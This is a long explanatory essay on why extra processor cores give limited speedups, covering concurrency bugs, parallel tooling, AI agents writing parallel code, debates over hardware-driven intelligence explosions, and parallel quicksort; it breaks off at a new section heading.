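Climate models now run into both difficulties. In *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution*, Klocke, Frauen and colleagues (2025) simulated the atmosphere, oceans and land on a grid with points 1.25 kilometres apart, using 20,480 GPUs. The model covered 145.7 days of climate per day of computing, so a century would take about eight months. They estimate that halving the distance between points makes a model eight times slower on the same machine, because it has four times as many points and needs twice as many time steps. Four times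 as many GPUs can handle the extra points, but the run still takes twice as long. Finishing in the original time takes at least eight times as many GPUs, each with half as many points as before, so even when the problem grows with the machine, each chip gradually has less to do in each time step.

A coarser grid shortens the chain, but leaves too little work for a large machine. With points 10 kilometres apart, the gains from adding GPUs began to decline at 40 computers with four GPU chips each, which simulated about 800 days per day. Klocke and colleagues put the practical limit for GPUs at about 3,200 simulated days per day, with points 40 kilometres apart. That is fast enough to study a century of climate, but it would provide enough work for only two and a half of those computers.

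## The view that the main obstacle is writing parallel software

Amdahl's and Gustafson's laws both describe a program that someone has already divided among cores. Many programmers think dividing it is the harder problem. In their view, much of the software that runs on one core could run on many, but parallel programs are so hard to write correctly that developers leave the other cores idle.

Herb Sutter, an expert on the programming language C++, made this case to programmers in *The Free Lunch Is Over* (Sutter, 2004), just as clock speeds stopped rising. He warned that new chips would no longer make existing programs much faster, because most of them ran in a single thread. He thought the biggest drawback of parallel programming was that it is much harder to reason about than sequential programming. But he still thought programmers could learn it, and that it was about as big a step as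 the move to object-oriented programming in the 1990s.

Edward Lee, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was less hopeful. In *The Problem with Threads* (2006), he argued that threads take away the most useful property of a sequential program, which is that the same input always produces the same result. When threads share memory, the result can depend on the order in which they run, and the programmer has to rule out every harmful order. Lee noted that people cope well with many things happening at once in the physical world, so he blamed the difficulty on threads rather than parallelism itself.

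### Races, locks and deadlock

Suppose two threads each add 1 to a shared counter that stands at 5. The result should be 7. A processor typically carries out each addition in three steps: it reads the counter from memory, adds 1 to its own copy, and writes the copy back.

| Step | Thread A | Thread B | Counter in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads 5 | | 5 |
| 2 | | reads 5 | 5 |
| 3 | adds 1, giving 6 | | 5 |
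| 4 | | adds 1, giving 6 | 5 |
| 5 | writes 6 | | 6 |
| 6 | | writes 6 | 6 |

Thread B read the counter before A wrote to it, so B's result overwrote A's and one update was lost. Programmers call this a race condition. The six steps can occur in 20 orders if each thread keeps its own three in sequence. Only two give the right answer, and in both, one thread finishes before the other starts.

The usual fix is a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time. Each thread takes the lock before reading the counter and releases it after writing. If B needs the lock while A holds it, B waits. The counter now always reaches 7, but the locked steps run sequentially. If every thread spends 10 percent of its working time holding the same lock, the speedup cannot exceed 10. Teodorescu (2020) writes in *Refocusing Amdahl’s Law* that locks are often the main source of sequential code in practice. Some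 of the sequential work in Amdahl's law may therefore come from how programmers protect shared data, and a different design could remove it.

Locks also cause a new kind of error, called a deadlock. Suppose a bank's program has one lock for each account, and a transfer needs the locks of both accounts. One thread is moving money from account X to account Y, so it takes X's lock and then tries to take Y's. Another thread is moving money from Y to X. It has already taken Y's lock and is trying to take X's. Each thread waits forever for the other to release its lock, so neither can continue.

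Programmers can prevent deadlock by always taking locks in the same order, for instance by account number. Lee considers this rule hard to follow in a large program. A function's declaration doesn't list the locks it takes, so a programmer has to read the code of every function it calls, directly or indirectly.

Lee shows how quickly problems build up in a short piece of code that stores a value and notifies a list of "listeners" whenever the value changes. Without a lock, one thread can alter the list while another is going through it, which will probably crash the program. Holding a lock during the notifications prevents that, but the program can deadlock if a listener needs a second lock. A third version copies the list while holding the lock and sends the notifications after releasing it. Two threads can then set the value in one order and send their notifications in the other, which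 leaves the listeners with the wrong final value.

### Why tests miss these errors

Two threads of ten steps each have 20 steps between them. Choosing which 10 of the 20 places belong to the first thread determines the whole order, so the number of possible orders is

20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756

Adding a third thread of ten steps raises the number of possible orders to about 5.6 trillion. A computer that tried a million orders a second would need 64 days to try them all, and real threads run for billions of steps.

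Repeating a test doesn't help much, because some orders occur far more often than others. A thread usually finishes the three steps of the counter update before another thread touches the counter, so the program can pass thousands of tests before it loses an update. A different machine may change which orders are common. Sutter met many teams whose programs passed heavy testing and ran perfectly for customers until one customer installed a machine with several processors.

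Lee's own group had a similar experience with Ptolemy II, a program for modelling systems with many parallel parts. The group began writing its core in 2000. Concurrency experts reviewed the code, and nightly automated tests on a two-processor machine covered every line. The program came into wide use, and everyone who used it ran this code, but the code did not deadlock until 26 April 2004.

Lee suspected that most multithreaded programs contained such errors, and that only the modest parallelism of existing machines kept them hidden. He predicted that computers would become nearly unusable if programmers made heavier use of threads on the next generation of chips. Multicore computers have since become standard and do not crash constantly, so the prediction was too pessimistic. This may be because programmers learned to avoid the errors, or because they avoided using many threads.

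### Studies of concurrency bugs

A concurrency bug is an error that appears only when steps in different threads, or other activities running at the same time, occur in a particular order. In *Learning from Mistakes* (2008), Lu, Park and colleagues examined 105 concurrency bugs from four large programs: the MySQL database, the Apache web server, the Mozilla browser and the OpenOffice office suite. They searched the projects' bug databases for words such as "race" and "deadlock", picked about 500 well-documented reports at random, and checked by hand which were concurrency bugs. Thirty-one of the 105 were deadlocks.

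Of the 74 other bugs, 72 came from one of two simple mistakes. The programmer assumed either that no other thread would interfere during a group of steps, or that one thread would reach a certain point before another. In one MySQL bug, a thread checked that a piece of data existed and then used it, but a second thread could delete it in between.

Repairs were harder. Adding or changing locks fixed only 20 of the 74 bugs, partly because a lock prevents two threads from acting at once but doesn't control which goes first. For 17 of the 57 Mozilla bugs, programmers produced at least one faulty repair before the final one. Of the 23 faulty repairs, six only made the original bug rarer and five introduced new concurrency bugs.

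Lu and colleagues could reliably trigger 92 percent of the bugs in their study by controlling the order of at most four memory accesses or lock operations. A tester could therefore find most such bugs by trying the possible orders within small groups of operations. The number of groups still grows quickly with the length of the program, but far more slowly than the number of possible orders of all the operations.

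Google designed the programming language Go partly to make parallel programming less error-prone. Go encourages programmers to have threads send each other messages through "channels" instead of changing shared data. *Understanding Real-World Concurrency Bugs in Go* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) analysed 171 bugs from six widely used Go programs, including Docker and Kubernetes, which run software in data centres. In 85 of the bugs, part of the program got stuck waiting for something that never came. Mistakes with messages caused 58 percent of these, even though the programs used shared-memory operations more often than messages. In one Kubernetes bug, a thread handling a request tried to send its result after the receiving thread had stopped waiting for it, and the sending thread then got stuck forever.

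Messages caused a smaller share, about 20 percent, of the remaining 86 bugs, in which nothing got stuck but the program misbehaved. Tu and colleagues also tried Go's built-in checking tools on bugs they had reproduced. The deadlock detector found 2 of 21, and the race detector found 10 of 20 within 100 runs each.

Concurrency bugs also take a long time to find. *A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Gong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 bugs fixed between 2019 and 2023 in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. They had survived for 1,258 days on average, compared with 765 for typical kernel bugs. Where the team could trace how a bug was found, people rather than automated tools had found it about two-thirds of the time. Almost all the bugs needed no more than two threads to occur, but 45 percent could not occur on the simulated machines used by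 the main automatic testing service, because they depended on particular hardware or settings.

All three studies cover bugs that somebody noticed, documented and fixed, so they can't show how many remain. They are good evidence that parallel programs are hard to get right, but none of them measured how much speed programmers gave up by staying with a single thread.

### What tuning one program can gain

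Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) argue in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* that, as transistors stop shrinking, computers will have to get faster mainly through better software, algorithms and chip designs. They expect these gains to be uneven and to have diminishing returns. Teaching slides by FastCode (2024) show how large the gains from software can be, with timings for successive versions of a program that multiplies two 4,096-by-4,096 grids of numbers on an 18-core machine.

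| Version | Running time (seconds) | Gain over the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 |
| Loops reordered | 178 | 6.5 |
| Compiler's optimisations switched on | 54.6 | 3.3 |
| Loops divided among the cores | 3.04 | 18 |
| Grids divided repeatedly into smaller blocks | 1.30 | 2.3 |
| Vector instructions added by the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9 |
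| Vector instructions chosen by hand | 0.39 | 1.8 |

The last version is about 53,000 times as fast as the first. Using all 18 cores accounts for a factor of 18, and the other changes together account for a factor of nearly 3,000. Reordering the loops and working in blocks help mainly because more of the data the program needs is then already in fast memory close to the cores. Vector instructions apply one operation to several numbers at once, so they are also a form of parallelism, within each core.

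Dividing the work among cores was one of the easier steps here, because each number in the answer can be calculated separately. The parallel version still reached only 5.4 percent of the machine's peak arithmetic speed, while the final version reached 42 percent. The example supports a broader claim than Sutter's, that most of a machine's speed can go unused because of how people write software, even when every core is busy. It is weak evidence about programs whose threads need to share changing data, where Lee's difficulties arise.

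### Tools that hide the threads

A programmer who needs to multiply matrices doesn't have to repeat this work. A single instruction calls Intel's mathematical library, which does the same multiplication in 0.41 seconds. The main reply to Sutter and Lee is that specialists can solve the hard problems once and put the solutions into tools for everyone else.

Fork–join tools let a program split into tasks that may run at the same time and wait where it needs their results. In Cilk, an extension of C, the programmer marks the splits with "spawn" and the waits with "sync", and the system assigns the tasks to cores. Teodorescu recommends replacing locks with such tasks, arranged so that two conflicting tasks never run together. He calculates that a program written this way could reach a speedup of 667 on 1,000 cores if it always had enough independent tasks, but he leaves open whether most programs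 can be written that way.

MapReduce, which Google developed for very large collections of data, hides even more from the programmer. To count the words in a billion web pages, a programmer writes one function that counts the words on a page and another that adds up counts. The system distributes the pages over thousands of computers, runs the first function on each page and passes the results to the second, so the programmer never handles a thread or a lock. Lee himself singled out MapReduce as promising. But he objected that ready-made patterns in general are hard to combine, so a program that needs several may be as difficult to understand as before.

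Some compilers, such as Rust's, normally reject code that could cause a data race, in which one thread changes data while another is using it without synchronisation. This doesn't prevent deadlocks or every lost update. For example, a thread might lock a shared counter to read it, release the lock, and lock it again to write the new value. The program has no data race, but another thread can still change the counter between the read and the write, and that change is then overwritten.

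Lu and colleagues estimated how much one such tool, transactional memory, would have helped with the 105 bugs they studied. The programmer marks a group of steps, and the system undoes and repeats them if another thread interferes. This could have prevented 41 of the bugs, and another 44 if the tool's designers solved certain problems, such as how to undo steps that had already written to a file. It would have done little for the other 20, most of which depended on one thread acting before another.

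AI researchers rely heavily on tools of this kind. In PyTorch, a popular library for AI programs, a researcher describes operations on large grids of numbers, and the library runs them on thousands of GPU threads using code that specialists have already tuned. Writing parallel software is therefore less of an obstacle for AI than for, say, a web browser. It becomes an obstacle again when a researcher invents an operation that the library doesn't cover efficiently.

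Cores may also sit idle because faster software would bring little benefit. In *Entering a Parallel Universe*, a 2009 news article in Communications of the ACM, Jim Larus of Microsoft asked what anyone would gain if the company's word processor ran a little faster. He also reported that Microsoft's speech recognition researchers expected a machine ten times as fast to reduce their error rate by only a few tenths of a percent, and that they wanted better algorithms instead. Their estimate applied to the methods they had at the time. Speech recognition later improved a great deal through neural networks, which combined new methods with much more computing. Sutter also conceded that most kinds of application are not naturally parallel, so some cores would stay unused however good the tools became.

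### Whether AI removes the obstacle

If the main obstacle is that people find parallel programs hard to write, AI systems that write them could remove it, but early results were discouraging. *Can Large Language Models Write Parallel Code?* (Nichols, Davis and colleagues, 2024) introduced ParEval, a benchmark of 420 programming tasks covering 12 kinds of problem. The best models wrote a correct sequential program in about three-quarters of attempts, but a correct parallel one in only about two-fifths.

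A year later, *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could write GPU code that was both fast and correct. The models were given 250 pieces of AI software written in PyTorch and asked for faster replacements. Without further help, the best models wrote correct code that matched PyTorch's speed in fewer than 20 percent of cases. PyTorch is a demanding baseline because it already uses code that experts have tuned.

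These scores are a poor guide to what AI can do at the end of 2026, because the models tested were much weaker than current ones, and today's agents can run a program, time it, read the error messages and try again many times.

More recent evidence comes from factoring. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on how hard it is to find the two prime numbers that multiply to give a large number. The public record for the RSA challenge numbers had stood at 829 bits since 2020. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026), Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September with the company's agent, Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September with the agent Claude. Both agents adapted existing open-source software to run on GPUs, then ran it on machines that would otherwise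 have been idle.

This is the kind of work that Sutter thought would hold programmers back, and AI agents did it well enough to break a six-year record twice in 16 days. The task suited them partly because the usual method for numbers of this size spends most of its computing on a search that divides into independent pieces, so the agents did not have to discover the parallelism. The answer is also easy to check by multiplying the two factors and comparing the product with the original number. There is no such check for a browser or an operating system, and an agent's tests could miss a race condition that occurs once in a million runs as easily as the tests of Lee's group did. It is also unclear how much the agents contributed to the records and how much the hardware did, because no human team adapted the same software to the same GPUs for comparison.

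A better test would begin with a random sample of widely used programs. For each one, researchers would time the existing version on different numbers of cores and estimate its work and span. They would then give the program to AI agents and to expert programmers with equal budgets, and compare every result with the best sequential version. They would also need to test many thread orders and keep counting bugs for several years, given how long such bugs survive in Linux.

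Suppose a program achieves a speedup of 3 when its work and span would allow 200, and AI agents raise it to 150 without adding bugs. Then programming was the main obstacle, and the agents have largely removed it. If its work and span instead allow only 4, the program had little unused parallelism, and the agents could do much better only by finding a method with a shorter span.

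## Two views on whether more processors mean more intelligence

People were forecasting human-level AI from hardware trends decades before anyone knew how to build it. Some expected machines to become intelligent soon after computers matched the brain's processing power, and then to keep improving as hardware did. Doubters replied that making a computer faster doesn't make it smarter. After 2004 they could also object that new hardware mostly added cores rather than making each core faster.

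### Matching the processing power of the brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec thought that AI improved at the same pace as the computers available to its researchers. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he predicted that cheap machines would match the brain's processing power in the 2020s.

He based his estimate on the retina, because robot vision programs did a similar job. As Moravec (1998) explains in a book chapter, the retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

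1,000,000 points × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so scaling up the retina's processing rate gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the brain. The best supercomputers of 1998 reached a few times 10¹².

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used Moravec's figure as a lower limit. For an upper limit, Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, multiplied the number of neurons in the brain by the connections (synapses) of each neuron, the signals each connection carries per second and the bits in each signal:

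10¹¹ × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

He rounded this to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Moore's law is the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. He took it to mean that processing speed doubled every 12 to 18 months. On that assumption, supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024.

Bostrom did consider whether the work could be divided among processors. One project of the time planned to borrow computing power from a hundred thousand volunteers over the internet. He thought this approach worked best for tasks that are very easy to parallelise, such as trying every key to a code. He expected brain simulations to be relatively easy to parallelise too, so many moderately fast processors would be enough if engineers could connect them. In a postscript from 2000, he noted that IBM's next supercomputer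 would get its power from massive parallelism, and argued that forecasters should therefore track how much computing a dollar buys instead of the speed of each processor.

Bostrom's figures imply that the brain is extremely parallel. Its synapses carry about 5 × 10¹⁶ signals a second, but if each neuron sends about 100 signals a second, a chain of neurons can pass on only about 100 signals one after another in that time. One second of brain activity therefore has work of about 5 × 10¹⁶ steps and a span of roughly 100. This supports his view that many slow processors could keep up with a brain, provided they can exchange signals quickly enough.

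The hardware arrived on schedule, with IBM's Blue Gene/L reaching 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second by October 2005, but Bostrom saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. This was only weak evidence against his view, because he had allowed up to another ten years for AI researchers to get machines of that size and had always said that intelligence would also need suitable software.

It is also hard to tell how much of AI's progress came from hardware. Moravec pointed out that AI researchers had been stuck for decades with computers running about a million instructions a second, and that machines began to read text and recognise speech once ordinary computers were a hundred times as fast. In an exchange published with Moravec's paper (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether progress depended on the computer a typical researcher had. If so, the field could speed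 up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and dismissing everyone else. Few people would expect that to work, which suggests that the number of researchers and their ideas matter too.

### The speed explosion

Some writers went further and argued that AI would speed up its own hardware. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this a "speed explosion". Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that AI systems as capable as people take over the design work. They take two years to design the first new generation. They then run on the new hardware and think twice as fast, so the next generation takes one year and the one after that six months. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, after which speed would be infinite if there were no physical limits. Chalmers takes this version from a 1996 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist.

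The argument requires each generation of hardware to make the designers think faster. If a new generation has twice as many cores running at the same speed, Amdahl's law applies to the designers' thinking. The table compares the two cases, assuming for illustration that 5 percent of this thinking is sequential and that the first designers run on a single core.

| Generation | Speed of thought if cores get faster | Design time (months) | Speed of thought if cores double in number | Design time (months) |
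|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 24 | 1 | 24 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 1.9 | 12.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 1.5 | 9.1 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 512 | 0.05 | 19.3 | 1.2 |

For the first few generations there is little difference. After that, designers who only get more cores approach a limit of 20 times their original speed, and each new generation takes them at least five weeks. They keep producing larger machines, but there is no explosion in speed.

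The real limit could be much higher than 20. A program that imitated the brain would need about 100 rounds of signals for each second of thought. If a machine with enough cores could complete a round in 10 microseconds, the program would think 1,000 times as fast as a person. To go beyond that, engineers would have to shorten the rounds with faster circuits, faster connections or a different program.

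Chalmers credits the speed explosion to Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, but Solomonoff's own model works differently. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), progress speeds up because there are more researchers, and no individual researcher has to think faster. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. Solomonoff assumes that

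- c grows each year by R × x, where R is the spending on machine researchers;
- x grows at a rate proportional to c, doubling every four years when c is 1 and every two years when c is 2.

More researchers make computing cheaper, and cheaper computing makes more researchers affordable. With R at 0.1, the number of researchers and the amount of computing per dollar both become infinite after about 11 years. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but he still expected the research community to grow at least a hundredfold in that time.

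This model suits parallel hardware better, because each machine researcher can run on its own cores. But it assumes perfect scaling, meaning that twice as many researchers always make progress twice as fast. If 5 percent of the research has to happen in order, progress can never be more than 20 times as fast as at the start. The doubling time of x then never falls below about ten weeks, and neither quantity becomes infinite, though growth at that rate would still be extremely fast.

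Hanson (1996) objected on a mailing list as soon as Yudkowsky's argument appeared. He replied that computing power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had not shown why it should double every two years of the designers' own time. Two years later, Yudkowsky (1998) described his scenario as an illustration of positive feedback and agreed that it was not a plausible forecast. One fault he listed was that it considered only speed and left out gains in intelligence. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), he proposed that each side state what return it expects from reinvesting in better minds, so that people could check those claims against history.

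### What defenders said about parallel hardware

By 2010, defenders of the hardware argument had to explain how a mind would use extra cores. Kaj Sotala, a researcher linked to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, addressed the problem in two papers. In *From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening* (2010), he accepted that a future computer might not think faster than a brain if its tasks did not parallelise well. He was optimistic because of Gustafson's reply to Amdahl, and because the brain is itself parallel, which he took to mean that general intelligence must parallelise well.

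His second paper, *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012), was more careful. It stated Amdahl's law and concluded only that general intelligence must involve at least some highly parallel algorithms. A computer thousands of times as powerful might think only modestly faster. Sotala thought the extra cores could still give a mind something like a larger working memory, letting it follow more trains of thought at once and consider more in each decision. He thought this could make it more intelligent, because brain size correlates with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species.

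The brain's parallel structure is good evidence that a machine doesn't need very fast processors to match a person. It is weaker evidence that a machine with a thousand times as many processors would be much more intelligent, because nobody has observed a brain of that size. Bostrom noted that whales and dolphins have much larger cortices than humans but no human-level language or abstract understanding, and concluded that a large cortex is not enough for these abilities. The correlations between brain size and intelligence may also partly reflect differences in how brains are organised.

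Sotala also suggested that an AI could use spare hardware to run copies of itself. If the copies exchanged information constantly, they might work together more like parts of one brain than like a group of people. He acknowledged that how closely they could coordinate would depend on the bandwidth between them, and that it was hard to estimate how much bandwidth they would need. Copying increases throughput straight away, but each copy still takes as long as before to finish a line of thought.

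J. Storrs Hall, a writer on AI and nanotechnology, took a similar position in *HEPP*, a Foresight Institute blog post on human-equivalent processing power. He argued that extra processors won't help much if intelligence is "strongly serial", but that if it can run in parallel, the hardware for AI is already available. He thought it can run in parallel, because the brain is parallel, GPUs suit visual and geometric thinking, and other AI methods such as search and statistics also divide well among processors.

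Hall's examples show that many parts of intelligence can run in parallel, but the steps that join those parts together also count under Amdahl's law. Even when a task divides well among cores, the gain in ability may be small. A chess program that considers 30 moves in each position and tries all of them needs 30 times as many cores to look one move further ahead in the same time, even if its search is almost perfectly parallel.

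### Whether better tools would be enough

In *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then director of MIRI, warned, citing the National Research Council, that the turn to parallel hardware had created substantial new difficulties for software developers. Computing per dollar had kept improving, but he was unsure how much longer it would. This was one of eight developments that he thought might speed up or delay AI, and he did not say that parallel programming would prevent it. He concluded that nobody should be 70 percent confident of AI within 30 years, or 70 percent confident that it would take more than 100.

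A systems engineer replied online that tools would solve the problem. The engineer said that data centres already ran parallel software on a huge scale, using message queues to pass work between programs, and that university research on automatic parallelisation looked promising. The engineer conceded that programs would gain less from each extra dollar of hardware than before, but expected the gains to remain exponential. When Muehlhauser mentioned the dark silicon forecast, the engineer said designers would get round it by stacking circuits in layers or using several chips.

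The engineer was largely right about tools for AI, as PyTorch shows. The engineer also expected an AI design called OpenCog to lead to a sudden, rapid takeoff in the 2020s, but the strongest systems of 2026 came from large neural networks. Tools cannot shorten a method's span, so the reply addresses Sutter's concern about programming but not Amdahl's.

### Why a faster mind may not be a smarter one

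Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so he does not count a speed increase alone as an increase in intelligence. Bostrom similarly uses the term "weak superintelligence" for a mind that has human abilities but runs much faster. In one online debate, a sceptic argued that neither a chicken's brain running 10,000 times as fast nor 10,000 chicken brains wired together would be superhuman.

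Others answered that an AI would start from human level. A human-level mind running 100 times as fast could do roughly the work of 100 people, and could also copy itself onto more computers. They thought this would make it dangerous, whether or not it counted as smarter. The sceptics replied that a person who cannot solve a problem in one day may still be unable to solve it in 100, and that a fast mind must still wait for experiments. Both points can be true, because extra speed helps most with problems a mind can already solve given enough time.

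The sceptics also argued that larger problems soon overwhelm extra hardware. Their example was the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. If each extra city doubles the work, a computer twice as fast can handle 1,001 cities instead of 1,000. *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that this describes the worst case for an exact answer. In practice, researchers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible. These results counter the claim that hard problems are hopeless, but they came from clever methods as well as computing power, so they do not show that hardware alone would solve such problems.

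The same article discusses an argument by the writer Ramez Naam, who applied this reasoning to the design of AI. Suppose that the effort needed to design a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. Naam calculated that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could only design one 70 percent as intelligent as itself. This seems too low, because the less intelligent team had already built something twice as good as itself. If the team has intelligence 1 and builds a mind of intelligence 2, the rule gives

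next intelligence = 2 × √(intelligence of the designer)

The following generations reach 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7, and the series approaches 4. Naam was therefore wrong about the immediate decline but right that there would be no runaway growth.

*Complexity no Bar to AI* objects that Naam held the hardware fixed. If the second generation instead has two copies of the designer, the third has four, and so on, and the copies share the work perfectly, then the number of copies also goes under the square root. Intelligence then doubles with each generation, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8. More hardware can make up for the growing difficulty of the problem, but only if design work divides well among many minds.

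### Thorstad's objection to the growth assumptions

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes a fuller case against an intelligence explosion. He accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that anyone has given good reasons to expect accelerating growth far beyond it.

One of his arguments is close to Amdahl's law. He argues that if a tenth of an algorithm's components cannot run faster, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times as fast. That is true if those components take up a tenth of the running time. He expects similar bottlenecks in making hardware, because someone has to mine materials, build factories and supply energy.

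He also argues that ideas become harder to find. Chipmakers' research became 18 times less productive from 1971 to 2014, so they had to spend vastly more on it to keep Moore's law going. He expects AI researchers to face the same problem, since they too would make the easiest discoveries first.

His most direct reply to the hardware argument is that ability does not grow in proportion to computing power. The number of transistors on the largest chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers in 2022 would have been 33 million times as intelligent as those in 1972. He also cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration.

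The evidence from games depends on the scale used to measure skill. Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which a lead of 400 points corresponds to expected odds of about ten to one. A linear rise in rating therefore means an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers noted that an argument for explosive growth can succeed on one measure of intelligence but fail on the logarithm of that measure. Asking which new tasks a machine can do with ten times the hardware is more informative than asking whether its score grows linearly.

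Thorstad makes a stronger case against Chalmers's main assumption, that a more intelligent machine is always proportionately better at designing intelligent machines. Chalmers supports it by comparing Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when there were many easy discoveries to make, and that Turing's talent for design was not simply a matter of general intelligence. Chalmers did not rely on hardware trends, since he thought the biggest obstacle to AI was finding the right algorithms.

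### Where the two sides part

The case for hardware-driven growth is stronger if redesigning software can remove sequential steps. Sotala cites a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times as fast in 2003 as in 1988. Faster hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms about 43,000. Such algorithmic gains could raise the limits that Thorstad describes, but they do not support the claim that hardware alone is enough.

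Depending on how well its processors coordinate, a machine's output could grow faster or slower than its number of processors. Solomonoff thought that a machine with n times the processing power would do far more than n times as much science, because its parts could share ideas more fully than people can by talking. But the parts have to exchange data over physical connections. Leitl (1996), in the same mailing-list discussion as Hanson, pointed out that memory bandwidth was hardly rising. Bostrom wrote that the number of connections between chips was a bottleneck for neural networks.

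The two sides also need evidence from AI training about how much of the improvement in modern AI models came from adding chips, and whether adding more can keep improving them. In 1998 Bostrom thought backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, worked well only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons. Modern AI models use it on a vastly larger scale.

Reasoning may be more sequential than perception. By the estimate above, a second of brain activity is about 100 steps deep, but an hour of careful thought could be 360,000 steps deep if each second builds on the one before. Sotala's extra trains of thought would help if a mind could explore many possibilities separately, but much less if it had to finish one long argument before starting the next.

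Research has the same problem on a larger scale. Solomonoff's model holds only if each additional researcher speeds up progress, while Thorstad expects factories, experiments and increasingly difficult ideas to slow the work. To settle this, someone would have to give the same research project to different numbers of AI workers and compare how long each group takes to get results of the same quality. Measuring how fast one AI system thinks would not be enough.

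## Can redesign remove the sequential part? Quicksort as the test

Quicksort, a sorting method, is a good test of how much of a program's sequential part a redesign can remove. Its obvious parallel version can never sort a billion items more than about 15 times as fast as one core, and researchers have spent decades trying to do better. A redesign is also easy to check, because it has to produce the same sorted list.

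### How Quicksort works

Tony Hoare published Quicksort in 1962, and the standard libraries of Java and C++ still use variants of it. Quicksort picks one item in a list as the pivot. It then partitions the list by moving smaller items to the left of the pivot and larger ones to the right, which puts the pivot in its final place. It repeats this on each side until no side has more than one item.

Take the list 5 2 8 1 7 3 6 4, with the first item of each list as its pivot:

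- Partitioning around 5 gives 2 1 3 4 | **5** | 8 7 6.
- On the left, partitioning around 2 gives 1 | **2** | 3 4. On the right, partitioning around 8 gives 7 6 | **8**.
- Two short lists remain. The items 3 4 are already in order, and partitioning 7 6 around 7 gives 6 | **7**.

The list is now 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8. After the first partition, the program never compares an item on the left with one on the right, so two cores can sort the two sides independently.

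### The obvious parallel version

The simplest way to use more cores is to give each side of a partitioned list to a different core, with one core still partitioning each list. To see how much this helps, suppose the list has n = 2³⁰ items (about a billion), every pivot splits its list evenly, and partitioning takes one step per item.

The lists halve in length 30 times before they are down to single items. Each of these 30 levels handles all n items, so the work is 30n steps. The span is much shorter, because lists on the same level can be partitioned at the same time. The first partition takes n steps, the two partitions below it take n/2 each, the next four take n/4, and so on:

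span = n + n/2 + n/4 + … ≈ 2n

The speedup can therefore never exceed 30n/2n, or 15, and half of the span is the very first partition.

On p cores, where p is 2ᵏ, some cores are idle until there are as many lists as cores. That takes k levels, which last n + n/2 + … = 2n(1 − 1/p) steps. All the cores are busy for the remaining 30 − k levels:

time = 2n(1 − 1/p) + (30 − k)n/p

With 16 cores, k is 4 and the time is 1.875n + 1.625n = 3.5n, so the speedup is 30/3.5, or 8.6.

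| Cores | Time with some cores idle | Time with all cores busy | Speedup | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.50n | 7.00n | 3.5 | 0.88 |
| 16 | 1.88n | 1.63n | 8.6 | 0.54 |
| 64 | 1.97n | 0.38n | 12.8 | 0.20 |
| 256 | 1.99n | 0.09n | 14.4 | 0.06 |

Amdahl's formula overestimates the maximum speedup here. Only the first partition is strictly sequential, and it makes up 1/30 of the work, so the formula gives a limit of 30. The true limit is half that because the next few levels can use only two cores, then four, then eight. The formula doesn't account for steps that can use some of the cores but not all.

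Sorting a longer list hardly helps either, so Gustafson's reply to Amdahl fails for this version. The ceiling on speedup is half the number of levels, and doubling the list adds only one level, which raises the ceiling from 15 to 15.5. Raising it to 30 would take 2⁶⁰ items, about a billion times as many.

Uneven pivots lower the ceiling on speedup. If every pivot leaves three-quarters of the items on one side, the span is n + ¾n + (¾)²n + … = 4n. The work also rises, to about 37n, so the ceiling falls to about 9. A random pivot does roughly this badly. *Parallelized QuickSort with Optimal Speedup* (Powers, 1990) gives three-quarters as the expected share of the longer side. In the worst case, the list is already sorted and the program always picks the first item as the pivot. Each partition then removes only the pivot, so extra cores have nothing to do. Programs usually guard against this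 by using the median of three items as the pivot.

### Partitioning with running totals

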